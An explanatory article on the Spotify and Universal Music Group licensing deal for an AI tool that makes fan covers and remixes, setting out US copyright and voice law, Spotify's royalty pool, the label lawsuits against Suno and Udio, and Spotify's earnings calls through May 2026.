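# Spotify and Universal Music Group's AI tool for fan-made covers and remixes

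## The rights in a song and how Spotify pays for a stream

On 21 May 2026, the streaming service Spotify and the record company Universal Music Group announced licences for a tool that will let Spotify's paying subscribers use generative AI to make covers and remixes of songs by artists and songwriters who agree to take part. Spotify had not launched the tool by early December 2026. At the end of October, Music Business Worldwide relayed a Financial Times report that Spotify planned to launch it in the first quarter of 2027, possibly around the Grammy Awards in February (*Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool*, 2026).

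Spotify opened in 2008 and offers more than 100 million tracks, free with advertisements or through its Premium subscription. It had 788 million monthly users and 306 million Premium subscribers in the third quarter of 2026 (Cobb, *Spotify Hits 306 Million Premium Subscribers as Revenue Grows 16%*, 2026). Universal is the largest of the three major labels, ahead of Sony Music and Warner Music, and also has a music publishing business. Its artists include Taylor Swift, Ariana Grande, Drake and Billie Eilish (Claims Journal, *Spotify Strikes Deal With Universal Music*, 2026).

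Anything a subscriber makes with the tool will use somebody else's song, and often somebody else's recording and voice. US law has separate rules for each, and they often have different owners.

### Song right and recording right

A piece of recorded music normally carries two copyrights. The song right covers the melody and words, and the recording right covers one particular recording of them, known in the industry as a master. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings*, a song's authors are its composer and lyricist, and a recording's author is the performer, the producer who records and processes the sounds, or both.

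Songwriters usually assign or license their rights to a music publisher, and performers under contract usually sign theirs over to a record label, in each case for a share of the income. The U.S. Copyright Office's *What Musicians Should Know about Copyright* treats the song and the recording as separate works that commonly have separate owners and licences. "I Will Always Love You" has one song right, which first belonged to Dolly Parton, who wrote it. Parton's recording and Whitney Houston's later cover each have their own recording right.

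The recording right is also narrower than the right in the song. Section 106 of the copyright statute, which the U.S. Copyright Office reprints in *Copyright Law of the United States* (2024), gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to copy a work, distribute it and prepare derivative works, meaning new works based on the old one. For recordings, section 114(b) limits these rights to the actual sounds on the recording. They don't cover a new recording of other sounds, "even though such sounds imitate or simulate those in the copyrighted ...". A sound-alike therefore doesn't infringe the recording right, however close it is to the original. Taylor Swift relied on this rule when she began re-recording her early albums in 2020, because another company owned the original recordings.

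Universal has interests in both recorded music and music publishing, and its agreements with Spotify cover both. But it can license only the rights it controls. A hit often has several writers with different publishers, so a Universal recording may contain a song in which Universal has a small share or none.

### One song in four versions

Take an invented song, "The Late Ferry". Hanna Brandt wrote it, and her publisher controls the song right. Joe Adair sang it, and his label controls the recording right. Mina Solheim is another well-known singer, who has never performed it. Four new versions would need the following permissions in the United States:

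| Version | Song right | Recording right | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A band's cover | Licence needed, but the publisher normally cannot refuse | None needed | No separate consent in the ordinary case |
| A producer's remix of Adair's recording | Licence needed | Label's permission needed | Usually comes with the recording |
| An AI remix that keeps Adair's voice | Licence needed | Label's permission needed if the remix uses sounds from the recording | Adair's consent may be needed if software synthesises the voice |
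| An AI cover in Solheim's voice | Licence needed | None for the finished version if all its sounds are new | Solheim's consent needed in states that protect the voice against such use |

The band has the easiest path because it can use a compulsory licence, which section 115 of the statute grants without the owner's agreement. Brandt and her publisher decide who records "The Late Ferry" first. Once they have authorised a recording and its release to the public, other performers may record the song if they follow the procedure and pay the royalty. The Copyright Royalty Judges, a panel of officials, set the rates where the parties have not agreed their own, and must aim for the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would reach. The licence covers only nondramatic works, which include ordinary pop songs but not opera. Adair's label has no say because the band uses none of the sounds on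 the label's recording.

The compulsory licence limits how much a cover can change a song, which matters a good deal for software sold on its ability to transform songs. Section 115, as reproduced by the legal-information site Justia, lets the band arrange the song to suit its own style, but the arrangement may not "change the basic melody or fundamental character of the work". A slow acoustic version would ordinarily be allowed. A version with a new chorus melody would be a derivative work, and the band would need permission from Brandt's publisher, who can refuse or charge any price. The statute gives no formula for deciding when an arrangement changes too much.

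Section 115 also does not clearly settle whether a streaming service could rely on it for covers that software generates at a subscriber's request. Spotify has largely avoided this question for Universal's songs by negotiating a publishing licence directly.

A producer who remixes "The Late Ferry" starts from Adair's recording, perhaps keeping the vocal and replacing the drums. The recording right covers any new work in which the original sounds are "rearranged, remixed, or otherwise altered in sequence or quality". No compulsory licence is available for this, so Adair's label can refuse. The remix also contains Brandt's melody and words. In its guide for musicians, *Sampling, Interpolations, Beat Stores and More*, the U.S. Copyright Office warns that a remixer may need licences from the owners of both the recording and the song.

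The same guide uses Lil Nas X's "Old Town Road" to show how one song can need several such permissions. The producer YoungKio built a beat from a sample of "34 Ghosts IV" by Nine Inch Nails and put it on an online marketplace, where Lil Nas X licensed it for $30. When the song outgrew the terms of that licence, he had to renegotiate with YoungKio and also get a licence from Nine Inch Nails for the sample. He managed both, but others with hits built on bought beats have had less success renegotiating.

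Remixers can't easily predict whether their work will qualify as fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts decide case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market. No excerpt is short enough to be automatically safe, despite a persistent belief among musicians that copying a certain number of seconds is allowed.

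If the software lifts Adair's vocal from the recording and puts new music around it, the AI remix needs the same permissions as the producer's remix, because the statute makes no exception for AI. The law is less clear if the software analyzes the recording and then generates a new vocal that only sounds like Adair. The label could argue that the result indirectly recaptures the original sounds, which section 114(b) also forbids. The software's maker could answer that every sound is new and that imitation is lawful. Even if the maker is right about the finished version, the system has probably copied the recording along the way, and copying is itself one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights.

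If the label owns the recording right, copyright law lets it license a remix without asking Adair, unless his contract gives him a veto. A legal claim over the use of his voice may not help him either. In *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by the singer Debra Laws after Sony used a sample of her vocals in a Jennifer Lopez single, under a licence from Laws's label. The court held that federal copyright law displaced her claim under California law. Spotify's opt-in rule, which allows a song to be used only if its artist and songwriters have agreed, therefore lets some performers refuse uses that they could not refuse under copyright alone.

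### The singer's voice

For an AI cover in Solheim's voice, as for any cover, Brandt's publisher has to be paid and may have to give permission. But if the software generates every sound afresh, the finished version does not infringe the recording rights in Adair's performance or in any of Solheim's own records. Copyright does not protect a voice as such, though Solheim can invoke the right of publicity, a body of state law that lets people control the commercial use of their identity.

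The leading case on imitating a singer's voice is *Midler v. Ford* (1988). Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. When she declined, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. The agency had licensed the song and did not use Midler's recording, but a federal appeals court held that she could still bring a claim, because California law makes it wrongful to deliberately imitate a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product.

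*Midler* concerned an advertisement, so it is less certain how far its reasoning applies to a track that people listen to for its own sake. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, more directly protects a person's voice, including simulations of it. The Act also allows suits against those who supply software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice without permission. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on its artist's behalf. Other states offer less protection or protect only some people, so Solheim's remedy would depend heavily on where she sued.

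The NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe), which has been before Congress for about three years, would create a national right over a person's voice and visual likeness. According to S&P Global, people and companies would be liable for distributing unauthorised AI replicas, and platforms that host them would be liable if they know the person did not consent. The act exempts some replicas that the First Amendment protects. It would also block future state laws on digital replicas but leave existing ones, such as Tennessee's, in force.

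Members of both parties reintroduced the bill on 20 May 2026, the day before the Spotify announcement. The law firm Manatt, in *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, counts this as the bill's fourth appearance, after a discussion draft in 2023 and bills in 2024 and 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), an announcement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on reporting by Politico. Without the federal bill, singers had to rely on the state laws.

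### Who owns an AI-made version

A subscriber who typed a request for a bossa nova version of "The Late Ferry" would probably own no copyright in the result under the Copyright Office's current position. In a January 2025 report, the Office concluded that copyright requires a human author, and that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output of present systems to make them its authors. People can still have rights in what they contribute. If the subscriber recorded her own singing and the software built an accompaniment around it, she could claim copyright in the singing, and she might also claim it in her selection or editing of the generated parts if that was creative enough. The Office judges case by case whether such contributions qualify.

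A band that uses the compulsory licence under section 115 gets no copyright in its arrangement as a derivative work unless the song's owner expressly consents, but it still gets the recording right in its own performance.

Even without a copyright in the new material, the bossa nova version is not free for others to use. It still contains Brandt's melody and words, and perhaps Adair's recorded voice, and the owners of those keep their rights. The May announcement does not cover who would own a cover or remix that a subscriber makes with the planned tool. A contract between Spotify, the rights holders and the subscriber could settle much of this, but it could not create a copyright where the law recognises no author.

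European law differs most visibly from American law in the rights that songwriters and performers keep. In the United States, the statutory right to object to the distortion of one's work, in section 106A, belongs only to authors of visual art. Brandt therefore has no such right in her song, and once she has assigned the song right, she depends on her contract if she dislikes a remix. In France, authors of every kind keep a right to the integrity of their work that they cannot sign away, and performers have a similar right in their performances. A French songwriter could therefore object to a version that the publisher had licensed. Spotify operates in 184 markets, and a licence from the companies that own the copyrights may not be enough in all of them. Where it is not, individual consent serves a legal purpose as well as helping relations with artists.

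### The royalty pool

Spotify does not pay a fixed price for each stream. It sets aside part of its revenue for rights holders, by its own account roughly two thirds, and divides this royalty pool mainly according to each one's share of listening. In its simplest form the calculation is:

payment = pool × (own streams ÷ all streams)

Suppose the pool for recordings in one country is $10 million in a month when listeners play 2 billion streams. Adair's recording of "The Late Ferry" accounts for 400,000 of them, or 0.02 per cent, and so earns $2,000. That works out at half a cent a stream, which is a result of the division and not a promised rate. If total listening rises to 2.5 billion streams while the pool stays the same, those 400,000 streams earn $1,600. To keep Adair's label at $2,000, the pool would have to grow to $12.5 million.

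The formula also pools each subscriber's royalty money with everyone else's, so the heaviest listeners have the most influence over where it goes. If someone plays only "The Late Ferry" for a month, Adair's label and Brandt's publisher do not receive the whole royalty share of that person's fee.

Spotify makes the calculation country by country and keeps subscription and advertising revenue in separate pots. Since 2024, the recording pool has excluded any track with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months. Subscriptions supply most of the money. *Spotify Q3 2026* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Premium brought in €4.487 billion of the €4.969 billion in revenue, about 90 per cent, although fewer than four in ten users were subscribers.

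Spotify pays separately for the recording and the song. The recording share, which is much larger, goes to the label or distributor, which then pays the artist according to their contract. An on-demand service in the United States needs permission both to reproduce the song and to perform it publicly. Since 2021, it has been able to cover reproduction with a single blanket licence from the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit that collects the royalties and passes them to publishers and songwriters. Performance royalties mostly go through societies such as ASCAP and BMI.

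A stream of the band's cover of "The Late Ferry" therefore pays the band or its label for the recording, and Brandt and her publisher for the song. Adair and his label get nothing from it. A stream of an authorised remix usually earns money for Adair's label too, on whatever terms it has agreed with the remixer. Every stream in the pool increases the total that Spotify divides by, so how it chooses to count fan-made versions will also affect rights holders whose songs subscribers never alter.

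## From unlicensed AI covers to the first licences, 2023 to April 2026

In the spring of 2023, people were sharing AI covers online that imitated famous singers performing songs they had never recorded. One used an imitation of Rihanna's voice to sing Beyoncé's "Cuff It", and another used an imitation of the late Freddie Mercury's to sing Michael Jackson's "Thriller". That April, Drake called an AI cover of Ice Spice's "Munch (Feelin' U)" in his voice "the final straw". A few days earlier, his label, Universal, had asked Spotify and Apple Music to stop AI companies from accessing its songs. Universal wanted such tracks removed, but a much more popular one was already online.

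### "Heart on My Sleeve"

An anonymous TikTok user called Ghostwriter977 released "Heart on My Sleeve" on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube and several other services on 4 April 2023. Ghostwriter977 wrote and produced the track, which was an original song rather than a cover, and used AI to make the vocals resemble Drake and The Weeknd. People who make tracks like this usually sing or rap the part themselves, then use software to replace their voice with the other person's, so the words, melody and phrasing still come from a human performer.

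Ghostwriter977 put a one-minute clip on TikTok on 15 April, and Universal sent takedown notices to several platforms two days later. Before it was removed, the track drew about 600,000 streams on Spotify, 275,000 views on YouTube and 15 million on TikTok. The BBC put its Spotify income at at least $1,888, about a third of a cent per stream, and Billboard estimated $9,400 across all services.

Universal had little basis for a copyright claim. Ghostwriter977 had written the song, so Universal did not own the copyright in the composition. The vocals only imitated existing recordings, so they did not infringe the copyright in those recordings. A claim over a singer's voice also cannot support a copyright takedown notice.

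The Verge found a more likely ground for Universal's claim in the song's opening seconds, where a voice says "If Young Metro don't trust you I'm gon' shoot you". The line is a tag that the producer Metro Boomin puts on his records. He had nothing to do with "Heart on My Sleeve", so the tag had probably come from an existing recording. YouTube requires a claimant to identify the part of a video that infringes, and Universal may have been able to point to the tag.

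Universal then had to report re-uploads to YouTube by hand, because YouTube's Content ID system finds copies automatically only for the owner of a work, and Universal did not own this one. A similar track without the tag would have left Universal with a weaker claim. Streaming services can also remove tracks under their own rules, regardless of copyright. In September 2025, Spotify announced that it would allow imitations of an artist's voice only if the artist had authorised them.

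### The lawsuits against Suno and Udio

Takedowns did not stop the companies whose software could produce thousands more tracks. Two American start-ups, Suno and Udio, let users generate a complete song, including vocals, from a typed description. In June 2024 all three major labels sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York, accusing them of "mass infringement". The Recording Industry Association of America, the record companies' trade body, coordinated the lawsuits.

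The suits concern the recording right and, above all, training. The labels say both companies copied their recordings to build the AI models. That claim does not depend on what the finished songs contain, so it avoids the difficulty Universal had with "Heart on My Sleeve".

In its answer to the lawsuit, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*, Suno admitted that building its service meant showing the program "tens of millions of instances of different kinds of recordings", and that these presumably included the plaintiffs'. Like Udio, Suno argues fair use.

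Suno cites two rulings on books in support. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a California judge held that Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude models was fair use, and called it "spectacularly" transformative, partly because the output did not resemble the books. Meta also won on fair use in *Kadrey v. Meta*. The labels argue that music is different because Suno's and Udio's songs compete with the recordings used to train their models. The *Kadrey* judge gave that argument some support, writing that flooding a market with competing works could defeat a fair use defence if the plaintiffs proved it. The plaintiffs in that case had not.

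The main disagreement is about which kind of market harm counts. If a court considers only whether a particular Suno track substitutes for a particular recording, most tracks will probably look harmless. If it considers how millions of cheap new songs affect income from all recordings, the labels have a much stronger case.

The labels have since added a claim about how the companies got the music. They say Suno downloaded it from YouTube by getting past the "rolling cipher", a technical barrier against downloading. Section 1201 of the copyright statute forbids circumventing measures that control access to a work. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*, the labels want up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, on top of up to $150,000 for each recording infringed. A win on fair use would not necessarily defeat this claim, because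 the circumvention is itself an offence, whatever Suno did with the music afterwards.

Suno has admitted that it obtained training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free downloading program, but says the labels have no standing to bring the circumvention claim. Udio, which faces the same allegation from Sony, argued that YouTube's barrier controls copying and not access. Section 1201 bans the act of circumvention only for access controls. In April 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein let Sony's claim go ahead, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026). He did not decide whether the barrier controls access, because that required more facts than the pleadings contained, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*.

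Warner has settled with Suno and Udio, and Universal has settled with Udio. Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, and only Sony is still suing Udio. The plaintiffs have also tried to make the cases much larger. The original complaint against Suno listed 560 recordings, for which statutory damages could total at most $84 million. The labels then had the audio-fingerprinting company Audible Magic search Suno's training data for their music. They asked to add 61,026 more recordings on 21 May 2026, the day Universal and Spotify announced their agreement.

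Judge F. Dennis Saylor told them to bring a parallel case instead. Universal and Sony filed one on 18 September over 60,202 recordings, according to *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) by PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases. At the statutory maximum, damages in that suit alone would be about $9 billion, well above the $5.4 billion at which investors valued Suno in June, though no court is likely to award that much.

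In its answer of 20 October, Suno pleads fair use and copyright misuse, the doctrine that an owner who abuses a copyright cannot enforce it (PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026)). Ten days later, Suno asked Saylor to pause the new case until he had ruled on fair use in the old one. On the same day, Saylor moved the deadline for motions on that question to 22 June 2027 (PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026)), so a ruling is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

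The Udio litigation has gone much the same way. On 29 June 2026, Hellerstein refused to let Sony add 30,442 recordings to the 333 already in the case, because they would "materially alter the scope of the case before me". Sony filed a second suit three weeks later over 30,117 recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*. In the original case, both sides are likely to ask for a ruling on fair use without a trial.

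A German court has ruled against Suno under different law, in a case about copyright in the songs themselves. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers in Germany, sued over songs used to train Suno's models. Suno argued that users were responsible for the output because they wrote the prompts, that US fair use covered the training, and that German exceptions for text and data mining covered the rest. The Munich Regional Court largely rejected these arguments on 31 July 2026. According to the law firm CMS, it held that storing protected songs in the model infringes the right to reproduce them, and that giving them to users infringes the right to make them available. The American labels will not be able to rely on the ruling as precedent, but it makes it harder for Suno to operate in Europe without licences.

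Songwriters' societies in Denmark and Canada have also sued Suno, as has the publisher Round Hill Music, which is seeking damages that could exceed $1 billion. In another proposed class action, the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists accuse Suno of exploiting their names and likenesses.

### Universal's settlement with Udio

Universal settled its lawsuit against Udio at the end of October 2025. Udio agreed to pay compensation and took licences for both recordings and songs, although the lawsuit had concerned only recordings. The companies planned a subscription service for 2026, with a new model trained on authorised music, where people could "customize, stream and share music responsibly" (Universal Music Group (2025)). According to the magazine Music Connection, Universal's artists and songwriters could choose whether to take part, and those who did would earn money both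 when Udio trained on their work and from what its users made.

Music made on Udio would have to stay there. Universal announced that Udio's existing service would immediately become a "walled garden", the trade's term for a closed platform, with fingerprinting and filtering. Udio had switched off downloads, and many users were angry because they had paid for a tool whose output they could keep. In response, the company gave them 48 hours to save their songs (LexisNexis' *AI song generator Udio offers brief window for downloads*). By July 2026 Udio had also hired a copy-protection company, BuyDRM, to secure its streams on devices that use Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's systems (Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026)).

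Universal has an interest in a closed platform because of how streaming services pay. If users can download songs from Udio, they can upload them to Spotify, where the songs can take a share of the royalty pool from Universal's own catalogue. Songs kept on Udio earn only what Udio pays under the licence. A closed platform also makes it easier to withdraw a version if a singer objects, since users have no downloaded copies.

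Copy protection cannot keep every track inside the service. A determined user can record one by holding a phone to a speaker, and the fingerprints are meant to help other services recognise such copies. But most people won't go to the trouble, and the labels are mainly worried about those who upload thousands of songs.

In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Universal and Warner over money from the labels' AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). A label's licence can bring in money without determining how much of it reaches the people on the recordings.

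### What Warner allowed Suno, and the other licensed services

Warner settled with Udio on 19 November 2025, again for both recordings and songs (Bloomberg Law's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025)). It settled with Suno the same month on looser terms. Suno's paying users would still be able to download their songs, up to a monthly limit, and could pay for more downloads. Users on the free plan could play and share the music they made but not download it.

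Suno introduced the limits on 3 September 2026, and they were slightly more generous to free users than Warner had announced. The table compares Udio's rules with Suno's, which come from Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) and Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*.

| Service and plan | Downloads | What the user may do with them |
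|---|---|---|
| Udio | None | Nothing outside Udio |
| Suno, free | 7 in total | Personal use only |
| Suno Pro, $8–$10 a month | 20 a month, more for a fee | Personal or commercial use |
| Suno Premier, $24–$30 a month | 60 a month, more for a fee; unlimited from Suno Studio, its production software | Personal or commercial use |

Suno, the most open of the licensed services, makes an exception for remixes of other users' songs that is close to Spotify's plan. Users can let other people rework their songs, but whoever makes such a remix may use it only personally and non-commercially, even after paying for the download.

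Suno said the caps would make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music". Some people had been generating songs in bulk, uploading them to streaming services and running up fake plays to collect royalties. Earlier in 2026, an artists' rights coalition had called Suno a "fraud-fodder factory". A limit of 20 downloads a month seriously hinders this kind of fraud but only slightly inconveniences someone making a birthday song. Fraudsters could still use Suno Studio, which allows unlimited downloads, though this would be expensive across many accounts.

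Suno's chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, defended the company's approach in February 2026 as "open studios, not walled gardens". The approach also suits Suno's business, because subscribers who want to release their songs would have little reason to stay on a closed platform. In September Suno had more than 2 million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Universal and Sony still had no agreement with the company.

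On 9 September 2026 Suno replaced all its models with a new family, v6, which it developed with Warner, the German music company BMG and the French distributor Believe. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, said the company trained v6 from scratch, without data from Universal or Sony, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). Suno also trains on its users' preferences, which it collects by making two versions of every song and recording which one the user likes better.

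The v6 models show that a company can build a general song generator without the two largest labels. A company building a tool for covers and remixes is less free to leave labels out. If Universal controls the recording a subscriber wants to remix, Warner's permission doesn't cover that recording, and the subscriber will notice that the song is missing.

Unlike Suno and Udio, Klay Vision, a start-up that Universal counts among its earlier AI partners, sought licences before releasing a product. In November 2025 it became the first AI music company to sign with all three major labels. Klay plans a subscription service that lets people rework existing songs as they listen. It is unclear whether they will be able to take the results outside the service.

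Universal has since licensed another service for the same purpose. On 10 September 2026 the voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced a platform, then still in development, where fans will be able to make remixes, mashups and "personalized vocal experiences" from the music of participating artists (ElevenLabs (2026)). Spotify's licence evidently did not stop Universal from licensing a rival with a similar product.

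### Spotify's path to a licence

Spotify's interest in AI remixes grew out of a plan to charge its keenest listeners more. In January 2025 it signed a new multi-year agreement with Universal covering recorded music and publishing. The companies said they expected new paid tiers, bundles and richer audio and video, but did not mention an AI remix tool. The agreement also included a direct licence from Universal's publishing company for the United States and several other countries. This mattered later because a publisher negotiating directly can allow changes to a song that the compulsory licence does not.

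In February 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Spotify was planning a tier called "Music Pro". Subscribers would pay up to $5.99 a month on top of their normal subscription for better sound, access to concert tickets and tools to remix songs. The price was ambitious, because an extra $5.99 would have more than doubled Spotify's revenue from an average Premium subscriber, which was €4.76 ($5.57) a month even a year later, in the first quarter of 2026. That average includes countries where Spotify charges far less than in the United States, and $5.99 was the top of Bloomberg's range.

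"Music Pro" did not appear in 2025. Ordinary Premium subscribers instead got some of the features Bloomberg had described: lossless audio, which keeps all the detail of the original recording, and mixing tools. The tools let people blend the end of one track into the beginning of the next, as a DJ would, but leave the songs themselves largely unchanged.

On Spotify's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, in early November, an analyst asked whether the major labels' hints about a tier for superfans referred to a Spotify product. Alex Norström, then co-president, said only that the company released products when they were ready and was working closely with most of the relevant rights holders. He then turned to Audiobooks+, an add-on for subscribers who use up the 15 hours of audiobooks included in Premium, and said Spotify would launch more add-ons in other areas. Equibles' *Earnings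 Call Transcript* (2026) includes the exchange. On the same call, Daniel Ek, who was about to step down as chief executive, said the new licensing deals gave Spotify "the flexibility to innovate".

Spotify had already announced, on 16 October 2025, that it would develop "artist-first" AI music products with Universal, Sony, Warner, Believe and Merlin, which negotiates licences for independent labels. It promised to do so through "upfront agreements, not by asking for forgiveness later". It said artists and rights holders would choose whether and how to take part, and would be paid and credited for the use of their work. It also said the products would connect them with fans instead of replacing them.

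Spotify's promise to get permission rather than ask for forgiveness set it apart from Suno and Udio, which had trained their models first and argued fair use afterwards. It also made Spotify slower, because it needed signed agreements before it could offer any songs, while Suno could sell a product as its lawyers spent years defending it. Spotify had little choice, since the companies that would have sued it also supply most of its music.

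The October announcement was a statement of intent, not a licence. Spotify gave no price or launch date and did not say what the products would do. It also promised "artists and rightsholders" a choice without saying what would happen if they disagreed, for example if a singer refused a remix that the label wanted to sell, or a songwriter refused one that the singer liked.

### The earnings calls of February and April 2026

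Spotify's new co-chief executives, Norström and Gustav Söderström, explained more on the February 2026 earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025. They had reason to, as Spotify's shares had lost about a third of their value in three months and several analysts asked whether AI threatened the company. Rich Greenfield of LightShed Partners described the pessimists' view that Udio, Suno, Klay and Stability would let people make music, then become streaming services themselves and take listeners from the more cautious Spotify.

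In prepared remarks before the questions, Söderström divided AI music into original songs and "derivatives", meaning new versions of existing songs, such as covers and remixes. He argued that original songs were good for Spotify wherever people made them, because "the cultural moment always happens on Spotify". A larger catalogue also makes recommendations more valuable, since listeners need more help to find what they like.

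This part of the argument depends on people being able to move songs off the services that make them. A hit made on Suno can reach Spotify if its maker uses one of their downloads on it, but a hit made on Udio cannot. If closed platforms become normal, people will have to listen to the music on the service where it was made, as Greenfield's pessimists expect. Spotify's licensing partners, Universal most of all, have been pushing the market toward closed platforms.

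Söderström thought Spotify could fill a gap in the market for derivatives of existing music. He said listeners wanted to interact with their favourite music and many artists wanted to let them, but "the absence of a rights framework" had kept AI companies working mostly on original songs. Film and television companies make a great deal of money from what they already own, he said, but musicians had no real way to do the same through AI. He said Spotify had "the technology and capabilities ready", along with the fans and the largest royalty pool, and would proceed "with artist support, not around them". The full remarks are in Complete Music Update's *Spotify Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

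Söderström's remarks give the impression that rights were the only thing missing, though he did not say so, and Norström strengthened that impression. Asked whether Spotify needed to invest in tools for creating music, Norström said it had long had all the necessary technology. Neither of them demonstrated the technology or explained how it worked, so investors had only their word for it. Spotify did have experience with listeners altering music. They had made 50 million mixed playlists and were adding more than a million transitions a day, but making a smooth transition between two recordings is much easier than making a convincing bossa nova version of one.

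Norström was just as confident of the industry's support, telling Greenfield that "No rights holder is against our vision" and that Spotify "pretty much" had the whole industry lined up behind it. This may well have been true of the labels and publishers, who had joined the October announcement. But supporting the vision did not commit them to license derivatives, and Spotify had yet to announce such a licence with any of them. A record company also could not speak for every singer and songwriter signed to it, each of whom would have a choice under Spotify's own principles.

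Greenfield also asked how much of the music on Spotify was AI-generated. Söderström would not give a figure. He said Spotify should not decide which tools musicians may use, whether electric guitars or AI. But listeners wanted to know how tracks were made, he said, so Spotify was asking labels and creators to tell them.

On the next call, on 28 April 2026, analysts asked directly whether Spotify believed in a tier for creating music with AI. Söderström again steered away from original songs. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify Co-CEOs outline AI ambitions and more on Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026), he said there was "an opportunity that no one is addressing right now for existing artists" and "We don't think existing artists should be left out of AI". His claim that no one was addressing the opportunity left out Udio, which had agreed with Universal six months earlier to build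 a service where people could customise licensed music.

Söderström was more specific than in February about why derivatives were hard, citing copyright and "the attribution problem of who should get paid what". When a user makes an original song with Suno, no one whose work is among the millions of recordings in the training data has an obvious claim to it. A remix has a known singer, label, publisher and several writers, who all expect a share. If a subscriber asks for the song in another singer's style, that singer may have to be paid too.

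Söderström said, "We love hard problems," and repeated that Spotify had the capabilities and technologies it needed. The two statements are consistent only if attribution is mainly a contractual problem. The parties can agree on fixed shares for a song's owners without new technology, but paying each contributor according to how much of the result is theirs requires measuring each contribution.

Norström said AI could pay for itself even if few people bought an extra tier, because more personal features keep people on Spotify for longer and people who use it more are less likely to cancel. Söderström described the audiobooks add-on as the tool Spotify had lacked for earning more from its heaviest users. A remix add-on could both bring in a fee and make subscribers less likely to cancel.

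In the last question of the April call, the analyst William Packer asked what protected Spotify from cheap AI music services, large technology companies that might give such tools away, and AI-first rivals with licensed music. Söderström pointed to Spotify's data on what people listen to. He said taste "is not a fact, it's an opinion", and that it changes so quickly that a model trained on a stolen copy of the data would be useless within two or three weeks.

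That advantage helps Spotify choose a song for a listener, but it does not give Spotify the right to change the song. In that respect, Spotify was no better placed than Udio or Klay, which had both signed with Universal before it did. Universal granted Spotify its licences 23 days later.

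## The agreement of 21 May 2026 and Spotify's Investor Day

Spotify announced its licences from Universal on 21 May 2026 at an Investor Day for shareholders and analysts in New York. The two companies published a joint announcement the same day, with three paragraphs about the tool and a statement from each company. Charlie Hellman, Spotify's head of music, added a few details on stage, and Spotify's press office gave a little more information when journalists asked. The companies did not publish the contracts.

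### What the companies announced

Universal licensed both its recordings and its publishing company's songs. Spotify needs rights to the song for every cover and remix, and also needs rights to the recording for remixes that use the original.

The tool will work only with songs by "participating artists and songwriters". Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify and Universal Music Group strike landmark deal* (2026) describes participation as opt-in, a term the joint announcement does not use, and reports that both the artist and the songwriters must have agreed. The companies did not explain what happens if only some of a song's writers agree, or if the members of a band disagree.

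The companies were also vague about whether the tool would include dead musicians, whose estates have been signing AI deals worth up to seven figures. When the financial news site Sherwood News asked, a spokesperson said only that fans could use the catalogues of participating artists and songwriters (Knoblauch, 2026, *Spotify surges to one of its best days ever*). An estate that controls the necessary rights could presumably agree on a dead singer's behalf, but Spotify neither confirmed this nor ruled it out.

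Premium subscribers will pay for the tool as an add-on to their normal subscription. Hellman told investors that these subscribers could try it "first", according to the transcript *Spotify Investor Day 2026* (2026), so Spotify may later offer it more widely. He also said that all Spotify users could play the resulting tracks, which the joint announcement did not mention. Spotify told Sherwood News that fan-made versions would be discoverable on the platform and not confined to personal libraries.

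For an artist deciding whether to take part, letting other listeners hear a fan's version is a bigger step than letting the fan rework a song in private. Spotify had 761 million monthly users at the time, and any of them might come across a fan's reggae version of a song before hearing the original. Hellman thinks this will help artists because fans will share their versions and bring new listeners to the originals. Spotify gave no evidence of this at the Investor Day.

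The companies promised artists and songwriters a source of income on top of what they already earn from Spotify. The new payments won't necessarily raise their total income. If people play a fan-made version instead of the original, the artist gains one payment but loses another.

Hellman also told investors that fans would be able to make covers and remixes legally "for the first time". This claim is too broad for covers, since anyone in the United States can already record one under the compulsory licence. The service is new because it lets people have software make a cover or remix from a major label's catalogue without negotiating with anyone.

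### "Artist-centric" and "responsible AI"

Sir Lucian Grainge, Universal's chairman and chief executive, called the project "firmly artist-centric, rooted in responsible AI". Norström was more specific, saying Spotify was building something "grounded in consent, credit, and compensation for the artists and songwriters that take part".

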